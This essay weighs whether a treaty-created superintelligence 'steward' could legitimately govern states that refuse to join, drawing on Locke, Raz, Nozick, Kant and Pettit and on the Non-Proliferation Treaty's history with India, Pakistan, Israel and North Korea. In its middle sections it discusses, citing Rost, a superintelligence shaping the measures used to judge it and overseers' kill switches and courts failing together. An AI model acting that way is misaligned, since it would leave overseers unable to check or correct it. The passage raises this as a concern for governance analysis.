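Following the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, Simmons argues that nobody is born under another person's political power. A right to rule is a right over particular people, so it has to come from some interaction between the ruler and those people. Only their free and informed consent can create it. A ruler therefore has no right over anyone who has not consented, however well it rules.

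Most philosophers now resist the middle step. They think that if a state is good enough that people ought to accept it, its merits already give it the right to rule. Simmons replies that those merits show only that the state is worth having. His example is a state that outsiders have imposed by force and that does nothing but protect everyone in its territory. However well it protected them, it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would. A superintelligence imposed on a state that refused to join the treaty would be in the same position.

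A more damaging objection is that hardly anyone has consented to their own government. Simmons observes that most people do not choose the state they live in, and that almost nobody chose to live in a state at all. If legitimacy requires actual consent, nearly every government is illegitimate. Simmons, whom Fives calls perhaps the most important voice in the sceptical tradition over the last four decades in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, accepts this conclusion. His position is consistent, but a holdout's government can hardly use it against the steward without undermining its own claim to legitimacy.

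The voluntarist view of international law avoids this difficulty by requiring consent from states instead of persons. On this view, a global institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by consent, through the recognised legal procedures. This view is the moral counterpart of the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state that is not a party to it.

Allen Buchanan, writing with Robert Keohane, objects that a government's consent is not the same as its people's consent. Many governments hold no free elections and abuse their citizens. A dictator with no right to rule has no authority to pass on by signing a treaty. Buchanan and Keohane add that it is then hard to see why an institution should need such a government's consent at all. By the same reasoning, a dictator's refusal to sign presumably does not exempt his people from the institution's authority.

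Voluntarists reply that, in practice, requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones, however those states are governed. Buchanan and Keohane think this protection is not worth giving tyrannies a veto. They also argue that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those institutions than within them. This argument is plausible for the World Trade Organization (WTO), but much less so for a steward. In MacAskill's draft treaty, votes depend on investment, so weak states could not protect themselves by their numbers. A steward could also do things to a small country that no great power can do today.

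Neither form of the argument rules out self-defence. In Locke's account, someone who stays out of civil society keeps his liberty but gains no right to harm his neighbours, and they may stop him if he tries. If legitimate authority requires consent, the steward's members may act against a holdout's dangerous project but may not govern the holdout.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account of legitimate authority that does not require consent. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour has reason to avoid the rocks, and will do better by following the local pilot than by trusting his own judgement.

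Applied to a steward, the argument would be that every state already has reason not to expose its own people and everyone else to a catastrophe, and that the steward can foresee such dangers better than any government can. A holdout would therefore follow its own reasons better by obeying the steward, so the steward would have authority over it whether or not it agrees.

The claim about existing reasons is strong for catastrophes but weak for most other things. A country's reasons for running its schools or courts a certain way depend partly on what its people choose, and self-government may be valuable even where an outsider would decide better. Raz's defenders could correctly reply that some reasons, such as the reason not to torture prisoners, hold whatever anyone chooses, but these reasons cover a small part of what governments do.

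Another objection is that being useful to people does not by itself give someone authority over them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking that knowing more than other people makes someone their boss the "expert/boss fallacy". Raz at least has an answer, because he does not base authority on knowledge alone. On his account, a pilot who knows every rock but steers for his own profit provides no service and so has no authority.

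The hardest objection for a steward is that its subjects could not judge its performance. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reads Raz as allowing that subjects may be unable to follow an authority's reasoning, provided that they can judge its record. Legislators can judge a central bank's record because they have their own economists and can see whether inflation hit the target. Rost argues that they could not do this with a superintelligence, because it would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also foresee which measures people would use to judge it, and shape those measures. Eventually, it might be the only one able to tell whether they captured what people cared about.

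A governing superintelligence could have a good record that nobody can check, and so could be legitimate without anyone being able to know it. Even if this is right, it does not help a holdout state decide whether to obey, because the state cannot tell a good superintelligence from one that only appears good.

Narrowing the AI's job is more promising. Rost suggests confining it to matters where people can judge the outcomes. People can recount chips and check whether a data centre was running what the steward reported. They would find it much harder to check whether the steward's orders had prevented a disaster, because a year without one looks the same either way.

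The service argument is more promising when humans run the institution. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. He thinks people can reliably identify the courts and law-making bodies that meet this standard. He also holds that countries are not yet so interdependent that justice between their citizens requires a common legal order that substantially erodes sovereignty. Superintelligence might make them that interdependent, though mainly in matters involving AI.

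Raz's argument could in principle support wider rule as well as stopping danger, since it sets no limit in advance on what an authority may do well. But it supports little in practice beyond orders about safety that outsiders can check.

### Standards for institutions

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard that requires more than state consent but less than a worldwide democracy. Countries need institutions in order to co-operate, but they disagree so deeply about justice that they would have hardly any if they supported only those they considered fully just. A critic could say that this is too lenient on powerful states, so the standard needs specific criteria, and it has three main ones.

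To be legitimate, an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also roughly live up to its own procedures and goals. The United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme failed badly at this in the 1990s. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under a scheme meant to pay for food, and more than half the companies involved paid kickbacks or illegal surcharges to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

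Alternatives pose a serious problem for the case for a steward. A halt on superintelligence, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, might remove most of the danger without creating a governing AI. Supporters of a steward would have to show that a halt would break down, or that the steward's other benefits were worth the extra risk.

Buchanan and Keohane also offer a partial answer to Rost. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution is breaking its rules, but they can usually tell whether it is refusing to give them information. Persistent refusal is a reason to presume the institution illegitimate. A government that could not follow a steward's reasoning could still notice that records were missing. The answer is only partial because outsiders must also be able to use the information without unreasonable effort, which they could not do with ten million pages of logs, even truthful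 ones.

Accountability alone does not make an institution legitimate. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A charter that gave founders votes based on how much they invested would have the same fault.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They do not require every such state to agree, and they accept that a few may choose isolation, as Switzerland did by staying out of the UN until 2002. A body created to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy just because a democracy waging one objected. By the same reasoning, a steward confined to preventing dangerous AI would not become illegitimate just because a democracy racing to build superintelligence voted against it.

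That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Buchanan and Keohane mean by "ruling" that an institution makes rules and uses incentives to secure compliance, and that others have reason to comply or at least not to interfere. They set aside the stronger sense, in which a state claims obedience and enforces it by coercion. They were writing about bodies such as the WTO, which generally have no coercive power and need states' consent for their major actions. A steward that could shut down a country's power grid would need a stronger defence.

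Under this standard, an institution that fails one or two of the criteria might still be legitimate in an emergency, if nothing else is feasible, the outlook without it is grim, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. Supporters of a governing superintelligence would appeal to this exception. But if people could not correct the AI, it would fail the last condition, however grim the outlook. The standard therefore supports a correctable institution that stops dangerous AI, but gives little support to ruling a democracy that has refused to join the treaty.

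### Nozick's independents

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate the area, but a few people, whom he calls independents, never sign up and go on enforcing their own rights against everyone, including the agency's clients. He suggests that this might have happened in America if settlers had not forced the native peoples off their land and some of those peoples had declined to join settler society. Independents are the closest parallel in political philosophy to states that refuse to join the treaty.

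Nozick starts from the premise that an agency has only the rights its clients transfer to it, and that "no new rights and powers arise" when they band together. But each client may refuse to let someone punish him by an unreliable method, such as reading tea leaves, so the agency may stop an independent who uses one. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid others to do things that only might cause harm must compensate them for the resulting disadvantage. The dominant agency may therefore forbid independents to enforce their own rights against its clients by risky methods, provided that it compensates the independents, most naturally by protecting them as well.

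One objection to the strict premise is that it allows free-riding. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that when people restrain themselves in a fair scheme that benefits everyone, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. A state that benefited from the treaty without joining would then owe its members similar restraint. Nozick rejects the principle because it would let people impose benefits on a neighbour and then demand something in return. In his example, a man who enjoys the music from his neighbours' public-address system does not owe them a day's work running it.

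The premise about risk is harder to defend, as Nozick admits. No theory of natural rights gives a threshold at which a chance of harm violates someone's rights. One possible test is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, which Nozick calculates for each person separately. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which sounds intolerable, but each person would face a one-in-a-million chance of death, and people impose small risks on one another whenever they drive. Nozick discusses the lawyer Charles Fried's suggestion that people would accept such risks in exchange for the right to impose the same risks on others. That exchange fails here because a chip-poor state has no risky AI project of its own and would get nothing for bearing the risk from someone else's.

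Small risks can also add up. Suppose ten countries each ran a project whose risk was tolerable alone, but the combined risk was not. Nozick holds that no association, however dominant, is entitled to choose which projects may continue. This counts against a charter whose members would keep training powerful AI while forbidding outsiders to do so.

Nozick argues that the agency's right to forbid something may depend on its compensating those it stops. He thus rejects the assumption that the agency either has the right and owes nothing, or lacks the right and should stop. He would compensate an epileptic who was forbidden to drive, because almost everyone drives and being unable to is a serious disadvantage. He would not compensate someone for being stopped from playing Russian roulette on other people. Building a superintelligence could resemble either case, since Nozick concedes that much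 depends on how one describes an action. Many countries do it if it is described as "training AI", but not if it is described as "building a machine that might kill everyone".

A ban that covered every country would leave the holdout no worse off than the rest, so under Nozick's principle it could probably claim no compensation. Under a steward, however, the members would have a superintelligence working for them, while the holdout would have neither that nor permission to build its own. The members would owe the holdout at least protection, and probably a share of the benefits. Nozick was not entirely comfortable using a principle he had not fully worked out, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never tried to develop the book's views further.

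The argument is weaker for states than for persons. Each client hired the agency himself, whereas governments would sign the charter for millions of people who had not agreed to it. Compensation would go to the holdout's government, which might keep it from the people the ban had hurt. These differences matter a great deal if anyone claims that the steward has inherited a right to rule, but little if the purpose is to stop a serious danger, because people may defend themselves without hiring anyone.

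A holdout can also use the argument against the members. The agency has no rights that its clients lacked, and an independent may judge the agency's own methods to be dangerous. Nozick raises the possibility that the independent would then have a right to defend himself against it. A holdout that sincerely thought the steward might escape control would have much the same complaint against the members as they had against it. The argument gives the members no authority over the holdout's prisons or tax laws, because these put no member at risk.

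### Kant on forcing states to join

Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), starts from the premise that a person who lives under no law threatens his neighbours merely by being near them. They may compel him either to join them under a common law or to move away. States live in the same lawless condition with one another and cannot move away, so it seems that they may force each other, including holdouts, into a federation.

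Kant denies that authority over states can be legitimate without their consent. He writes that states already have a legal constitution of their own, and so have "outgrown compulsion from others" to submit to a wider constitution based on what those others think is right. He proposes a voluntary league that would keep the peace and gradually spread to more states.

Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) argues that Kant kept a world federation as his ideal and rejected only the use of force to bring states into it. Readers have usually thought that he settled for a league because he considered a federation unrealistic. In the 1780s he had treated states as fully analogous to persons, but he later saw where the analogy failed. He thought that people with no government gain from any legal order, even a bad one, but that people who already have a state can lose under a federation,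 because the strongest states would write its laws and might destroy freedoms that a weaker country had secured.

According to Kleingeld, Kant has a more basic objection than that risk. Kant thinks of a state as a union of people who, at least ideally, make their own laws, and forcing it to join overrides those people even when the aim is to help them. If the risk were his main objection, he would have to let a group of just states force a despotic one to join, and he does not.

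The philosopher Thomas Carson disagrees, arguing in an essay on what Kant should have said that the great powers, or the nuclear powers, could agree on a world government and then compel everyone else to join. A charter that the leading AI powers imposed on other states would be very similar. Kleingeld replies that the citizens of the compelled states would lose their political autonomy and that the process is plainly despotic.

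People under a despot arguably have little autonomy, but Kleingeld replies that they may want to be rid of the despot without wanting this particular federation and its conception of justice. She cites revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States, which all tried and failed to impose their own version of republicanism or democracy on other peoples.

Critics have also said that a voluntary league is useless. Friedrich Gentz wrote in 1800 that states would honour such a treaty only until one of them had both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld points out that a league can still mediate, prevent some wars and shorten others, which gives countries time to improve. This is a good reply about war, but it assumes that countries can try again after the league fails, and they might not be able to if it fails even once to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence.

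This is a reason to stop dangerous projects, and stopping them is compatible with Kant's argument. He approves of citizens who train to defend their country, though how far defence may go is a separate question. He objects to forcing a state under a common government, so his argument is firmly against ruling the state beyond stopping those projects.

In a footnote, Kant considers whether a vastly superior mind would have a right to command. He imagines the most sublime reason in the world apart from God, which he calls the great Aeon. If he and the Aeon each do their duty in their own posts, he sees no reason why only he should have to obey and only the Aeon should have the right to give orders.

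### Domination by a kind master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily, even if it never does. For example, a kind master who never gives an order still dominates his slave. As Rost explains, Pettit thinks people escape domination by those in power only if they share equally in controlling them. A steward would have enormous power to interfere, so however benevolent it was, it would dominate anyone without an equal share of control, and holdouts would have the least control of all.

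One objection is that unused power harms nobody, and that small countries already live beside states that could crush them. A follower of Pettit would reply that those countries are dominated too. But this view also provides an argument for a steward, because a steward that people could control might reduce the amount of domination in the world by preventing one AI power from dominating everyone else.

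Rost doubts that votes, courts and kill switches in the charter would be enough to secure that control. The European Commission is unelected and has considerable power over member states, but governments, courts and the European Parliament can understand what it is doing and overrule it. A right to overrule a superintelligence would mean little if nobody could use it in practice. Rost concludes that safeguards which normally back each other up would fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge what the AI is doing.

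A critic might call this result predetermined, since the tests come from democratic theory and the AI is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the accountability test. Rost leaves open whether several superintelligent systems that checked one another would do better than one.

Even if member states could control the superintelligence, a state that refused to join would have no vote on its mandate and no power to shut it down. Members could reduce this imbalance, though not remove it, by letting non-members challenge the superintelligence's orders before judges those non-members had helped choose, and by requiring a human decision before any use of force.

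Pettit's argument therefore does not justify giving a steward wider authority. It casts doubt even on the narrower job of stopping projects, because an AI able to stop any project anywhere would have the kind of power he objects to. Governments could stop a particular project themselves, under rules that bind them, without leaving such an AI in place afterwards.

### Three refusals

The easiest case is a harmless state, such as the chip-poor one. It endangers nobody, so Nozick's agency has nothing to forbid. Only the service argument offers any support for a steward's authority, since the steward might run the country's hospitals better than its ministers do. But the ministers could take the steward's advice without owing it obedience. The state also has a grievance, because the members have exposed it without its consent to whatever risk their superintelligence carries.

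A democracy that refuses by referendum has a much stronger claim to govern itself than if its government alone had refused. The referendum is a very good reason not to rule the country, but hardly any reason to let it finish a project in its data centres that might kill people elsewhere, because its voters cannot accept that risk on behalf of foreigners. As Buchanan and Keohane observe, a people's right to govern itself is not absolute, and democratic governments tend to disregard the legitimate interests of people abroad.

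Voters who reject joining the charter have not given their government a mandate to build a rival superintelligence. If they refused because they thought the steward unsafe, the members should take that concern seriously.

Suppose that an autocrat refuses to join although most of his people would have joined. Voluntarists must respect his decision, which is a good reason to doubt voluntarism. But it does not follow that the steward may take over. The people have not actually consented, and for Simmons only actual consent creates a right to rule. A steward might predict the result of a referendum so accurately that the steward's supporters would be tempted not to hold one. But the people might still want to vote or to set conditions, and some might change their minds once they could argue about it in public.

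The autocrat has little standing to complain, but his subjects still do. If his AI project seriously endangers other countries, they have the same case for stopping it as they would against a democracy. If he begins massacring his own people, outsiders may be justified in stopping that too. Kant would object, since he allows outsiders to take sides only once a rebellion has split the state in two. Either intervention would be coercion justified in a single case, and it would have to end. The steward could govern the country afterwards only if people who were free to refuse invited it to.

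## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with India, Pakistan and Israel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, and almost every country has joined it. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty's members restricted nuclear trade with all three countries and imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for a few years, but they did not claim any right to govern any of the three. In the end, the members mostly tolerated their weapons.

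### The bargain of 1968

The treaty has two classes of member. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Nuclear-weapon states that join promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Every other member promises never to acquire them, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, members share civilian nuclear technology, and all of them promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for this.

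The 1967 cut-off is very hard to move because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. A country that first tested after 1966 can therefore join only by giving up its weapons.

The treaty also affects outsiders through its members' exports. A member may sell nuclear material to a country without recognised weapons only if the IAEA can inspect what it sells. Unlike a member, a buyer outside the treaty does not have to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection. For more than 20 years, holdouts could therefore often buy nuclear goods on easier terms than members could.

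When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, four countries opposed it and 21 abstained, including India, France, Argentina and Brazil, according to the IAEA's published list. Pakistan and Israel neither opposed it nor abstained, and they were not among the two absentees, so they must have voted in favour. Of the 25 countries that opposed the treaty or abstained, only India has still not joined it.

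The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. That figure includes North Korea, whose exit is disputed. Apart from the three nuclear holdouts, the only UN member that has not joined is South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. It is the NPT's nearest equivalent to the chip-poor state, because it has no nuclear programme and hardly anyone minds its absence.

### India's refusal

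India helped to negotiate the treaty and then rejected it as discriminatory. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons with no deadline for disarming, while every other member had to renounce them for good. Indian officials later called this "nuclear apartheid". India also had security concerns about China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty would have recognised China's arsenal while forbidding India from building one.

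The complaint that the treaty discriminated was fair, but it does not explain why a state would build nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil made much the same complaint and never built any. A government that objected only to the unfairness could have stayed out of the treaty without building weapons.

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Canada thought India had broken a separate promise to Canada, and ended nuclear co-operation.

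In response, seven exporting governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was a founding member although it had not joined the NPT, so one holdout was helping to restrict trade with other holdouts. In 1992 the group closed the loophole in the treaty by agreeing to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear facilities. The five recognised nuclear powers were exempt from this condition.

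These restrictions slowed India's nuclear power programme and left it short of uranium, but they did not stop its weapons programme. India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, and this time declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan said it would join if India did. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, its leader, started a weapons programme in early 1972, weeks after Pakistan had lost a war with India and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. Pakistan later proposed that the two countries join the NPT together or make South Asia a nuclear-free zone. India refused because neither plan dealt with China, so Pakistan stayed out of the treaty too.

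A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a firm that served the uranium-enrichment industry. He brought centrifuge designs home in 1975 and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He and his associates later sold the technology abroad. Their known customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea, all parties to the NPT when they began buying. These sales probably did the treaty more harm than Pakistan's own nuclear weapons did. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him at once. How much the government knew about the sales is still disputed.

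American policy towards Pakistan depended more on the Cold War than on Pakistan's behaviour. The United States cut off most aid in 1979 over the enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and resumed the aid, although the nuclear programme continued. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left, President George H. W. Bush would no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb, and the aid stopped again.

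Pakistan held its own tests on 28 and 30 May 1998, within three weeks of India's.

### What the 1998 tests cost

On 6 June 1998, the UN Security Council condemned both sets of tests in *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*. It demanded that India and Pakistan conduct no more tests, called on them to stop their weapons programmes, and urged them to join the NPT "without delay and without conditions". It also stated that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. The vote was unanimous, but the Council imposed no sanctions and said only that it was ready to consider further steps.

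The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) records the debate, which helps to explain why the resolution went no further. Russia's delegate, Sergey Lavrov, thought the sanctions some countries had already imposed were unjustified. Canada worried that if the number of official nuclear states rose to seven, others would want to join them. New Zealand argued that the duty to pursue disarmament applied to India and Pakistan as much as to anyone, the claim on which the Marshall Islands would later sue them. Pakistan replied that India had left it no choice, that the resolution helped the five official nuclear powers legitimise their arsenals, and that non-proliferation was, strictly speaking, outside the Security Council's competence.

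Pakistan's argument that the Security Council lacked authority was weak, because the Council decides for itself what threatens peace. Pakistan's complaint about the five powers was stronger, because all five had vetoes as well as nuclear weapons, and Costa Rica's delegate admitted that the Council had not protested against earlier tests "for reasons of global balance".

India and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, and both kept making nuclear weapons after UN Security Council Resolution 1172 called on them to stop in 1998. Neither had tested again by the end of 2025, but each had announced its own moratorium, so the resolution may have done little to prevent further tests.

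American law required harsher measures. The United States ended most aid and arms sales to India and Pakistan, stopped American banks lending to their governments, and opposed World Bank loans to them. It began easing these sanctions almost immediately. Congress exempted credit for food exports in July 1998, because American farmers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan, and President Clinton eased other measures that autumn. After a little over three years, President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries. He did so on 22 September 2001, 11 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he wanted their help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

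In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection. No other holdout has received this exemption. In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones, and keep its moratorium on testing. India could now buy foreign uranium and reactors while staying out of the NPT and keeping its bombs.

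Supporters of the deal said it put more Indian reactors under inspection than criticism ever had, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not sold its technology. Opponents answered that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons. They also asked why any country should honour the treaty's restrictions if a large enough country could have the benefits without them. Pakistan requested the same exemption and did not get it.

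India had an estimated 190 warheads in January 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, and Pakistan had around 170, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). India's arsenal is now partly meant for use against China.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s. Its leaders believed that a small country with hostile neighbours, founded three years after the Holocaust, could not rely on other countries' promises for its survival. The United States pressed Israel to sign the NPT, but it declined.

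On 26 September 1969 President Nixon met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, in private. Neither government has published what they agreed, but historians have pieced it together from declassified American papers. Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the treaty. American officials stopped their visits to the Dimona nuclear complex, which had begun in the early 1960s. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has around 90 warheads, and report that in 2025 it stepped up construction at a new site at Dimona without disclosing the purpose.

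Israel has faced few consequences for staying outside the treaty. In 1981 the Security Council called on it to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection, and it did not comply. No resolution like 1172 followed, largely because Israel had made no open test for the Council to condemn and had an ally with a veto. According to the United Nations' record of the 1998 debate, the United Arab Emirates accused the Council of a double standard, and Egypt and Iran also complained that Israel remained outside the treaty.

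None of the three suffered much merely for refusing to join the treaty. India stayed out for four years before its first test without losing its foreign suppliers, and the measures that hurt came after a test or, in Pakistan's case, after evidence of a weapons programme. Israel made it easy for friendly governments to ignore its nuclear programme by saying little about it. Members of a superintelligence treaty might be similarly tempted to tolerate a holdout that said nothing about what was in its data centres, particularly an ally.

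### Why other holdouts joined

France and China stayed out of the treaty for more than 20 years. France said it would behave as if it had joined, while China denounced the treaty as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly. Both joined in 1992. Because they had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's cut-off date, they could join as recognised nuclear powers without giving up any warheads. Their joining therefore gives little reason to expect that a country will sign a treaty that makes it give up something it values.

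South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and disclosed them only in 1993. F. W. de Klerk's government no longer faced Cuban troops in Angola or a Soviet Union that could back them, and it wanted to end the country's isolation as apartheid ended. Sceptics add that it did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by Nelson Mandela's party.

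Argentina and Brazil had no bombs, but their military governments enriched uranium in secret and watched each other nervously. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, each country's president visited the other's enrichment plants. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995. During the 1998 debate, Argentina's delegate offered these visits as an example to India and Pakistan, according to the United Nations. Brazil's delegate also spoke, although Brazil did not join the NPT until that September.

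In all these cases except perhaps France's, the state joined after something outside the treaty changed, whether a threat receded, a government fell or a rival became less frightening. Trade restrictions and diplomatic pressure probably helped, especially in Latin America, but nobody forced these states to join. India and Pakistan have had no such change, and in May 2025 they fought their most serious armed conflict in decades.

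### North Korea joins and leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when it wanted Soviet reactors. IAEA inspectors who arrived in 1992 found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect and negotiated a deal with the United States for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

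A party may leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice and state its reasons. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 it had around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 90.

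The Security Council treated North Korea far more harshly than it had treated India or Pakistan, imposing mandatory sanctions in 2006 and tightening them repeatedly. The sanctions made the country poorer but did not disarm it. The harsher treatment was partly justified, because North Korea had probably broken the treaty while it was still a member. But it also had fewer allies and a smaller economy, which may have mattered as much as the legal difference.

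### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Countries trying to stop nuclear programmes by bombing them have mostly attacked members of the treaty. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all parties to the treaty. No bombing has set back the programmes of India, Pakistan or Israel.

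There are two partial exceptions. Iraq fired missiles towards Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. During a war in May 2025, Indian aircraft and missiles struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. India was not trying to disarm Pakistan, and Kristensen and Korda report that both countries took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

An attacker wants to strike before the target can retaliate with a nuclear weapon. The three holdouts gained that ability early or had powerful friends while they were developing it. The members that were attacked were ones their enemies suspected of cheating, and IAEA findings supported those suspicions before the attacks on Iran and after the attack on Syria. The attacks therefore don't show that membership invites attack, but membership did not protect these states, and a government deciding whether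 to sign will remember that.

In November 2026, the Iranian parliament was debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported that a senior member of parliament had questioned whether the treaty was still relevant after the attacks. By 23 November, the head of parliament's national security committee was promising to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided on it, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. If Iran leaves, it will be the second country to do so.

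### The 2026 review conference

The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. In 2026 diplomats from 130 states talked for four weeks in New York, and on 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities.

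This was the third failure in a row. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its army was occupying. In 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, a dispute largely about Israel. Israel had no vote because it had never joined the treaty, but it was also part of the dispute at another failed conference.

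Viet called the third failure disastrous. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. His view has some merit, because the treaty's duties continue whether or not its members can agree on eight pages of text. The Arms Control Association also reports that states stressed their general support for the treaty throughout the conference. But three failures make it harder for the members to fix anything, and a member's threat to leave is more serious than the lack of an agreed document.

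### Did holding out pay?

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are now nine. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, together have about 450 of the world's 12,187 warheads, less than 4 per cent. Israel probably had its first devices by 1967, before the treaty came into force in 1970. Since then, only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea are known to have built their first bombs, and South Africa gave its bombs up. On this reading, the treaty has remained effective even though three states refused to join.

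The treaty may not be why most countries never built a bomb. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and many other countries never wanted a bomb or could not afford one. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) reports a common warning that history cannot be rerun to see what would have happened otherwise. The treaty probably helped by letting neighbours check that each other's programmes were peaceful, but nobody can say how much.

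The opposite reading is that governments have learned from the three that refusing to join benefits a state. India kept its weapons and regained access to nuclear trade. Israel faced few consequences. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and joined the NPT, and Russia later invaded it. It is easy to see why a North Korean or Iranian official would conclude that a state is safer with nuclear weapons.

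India's success in holding out is a poor guide for most countries. India waited 34 years for its exemption, and got it because the United States wanted a large democracy as a partner against China. Pakistan held out just as firmly and has never received the same terms. Holding out benefited states that already had a strong reason to want nuclear weapons, especially those with something else to offer a great power. Other governments do not seem to have found the example tempting, since dozens joined the treaty after India's first test and only one has announced that it was leaving. The treaty's record so far fits better with the view that it can tolerate a few holdouts than with the view that they encourage others to refuse, though both are partly right. Iran's departure would considerably strengthen the second view.

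### How far the comparison holds for superintelligence

The effort to limit nuclear weapons continued despite the NPT's failures, though Pakistan's bomb made South Asia more dangerous and Khan's sales made several other places more dangerous. By contrast, Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would probably lead to human extinction, even if the treaty had kept 190 other countries from building one.

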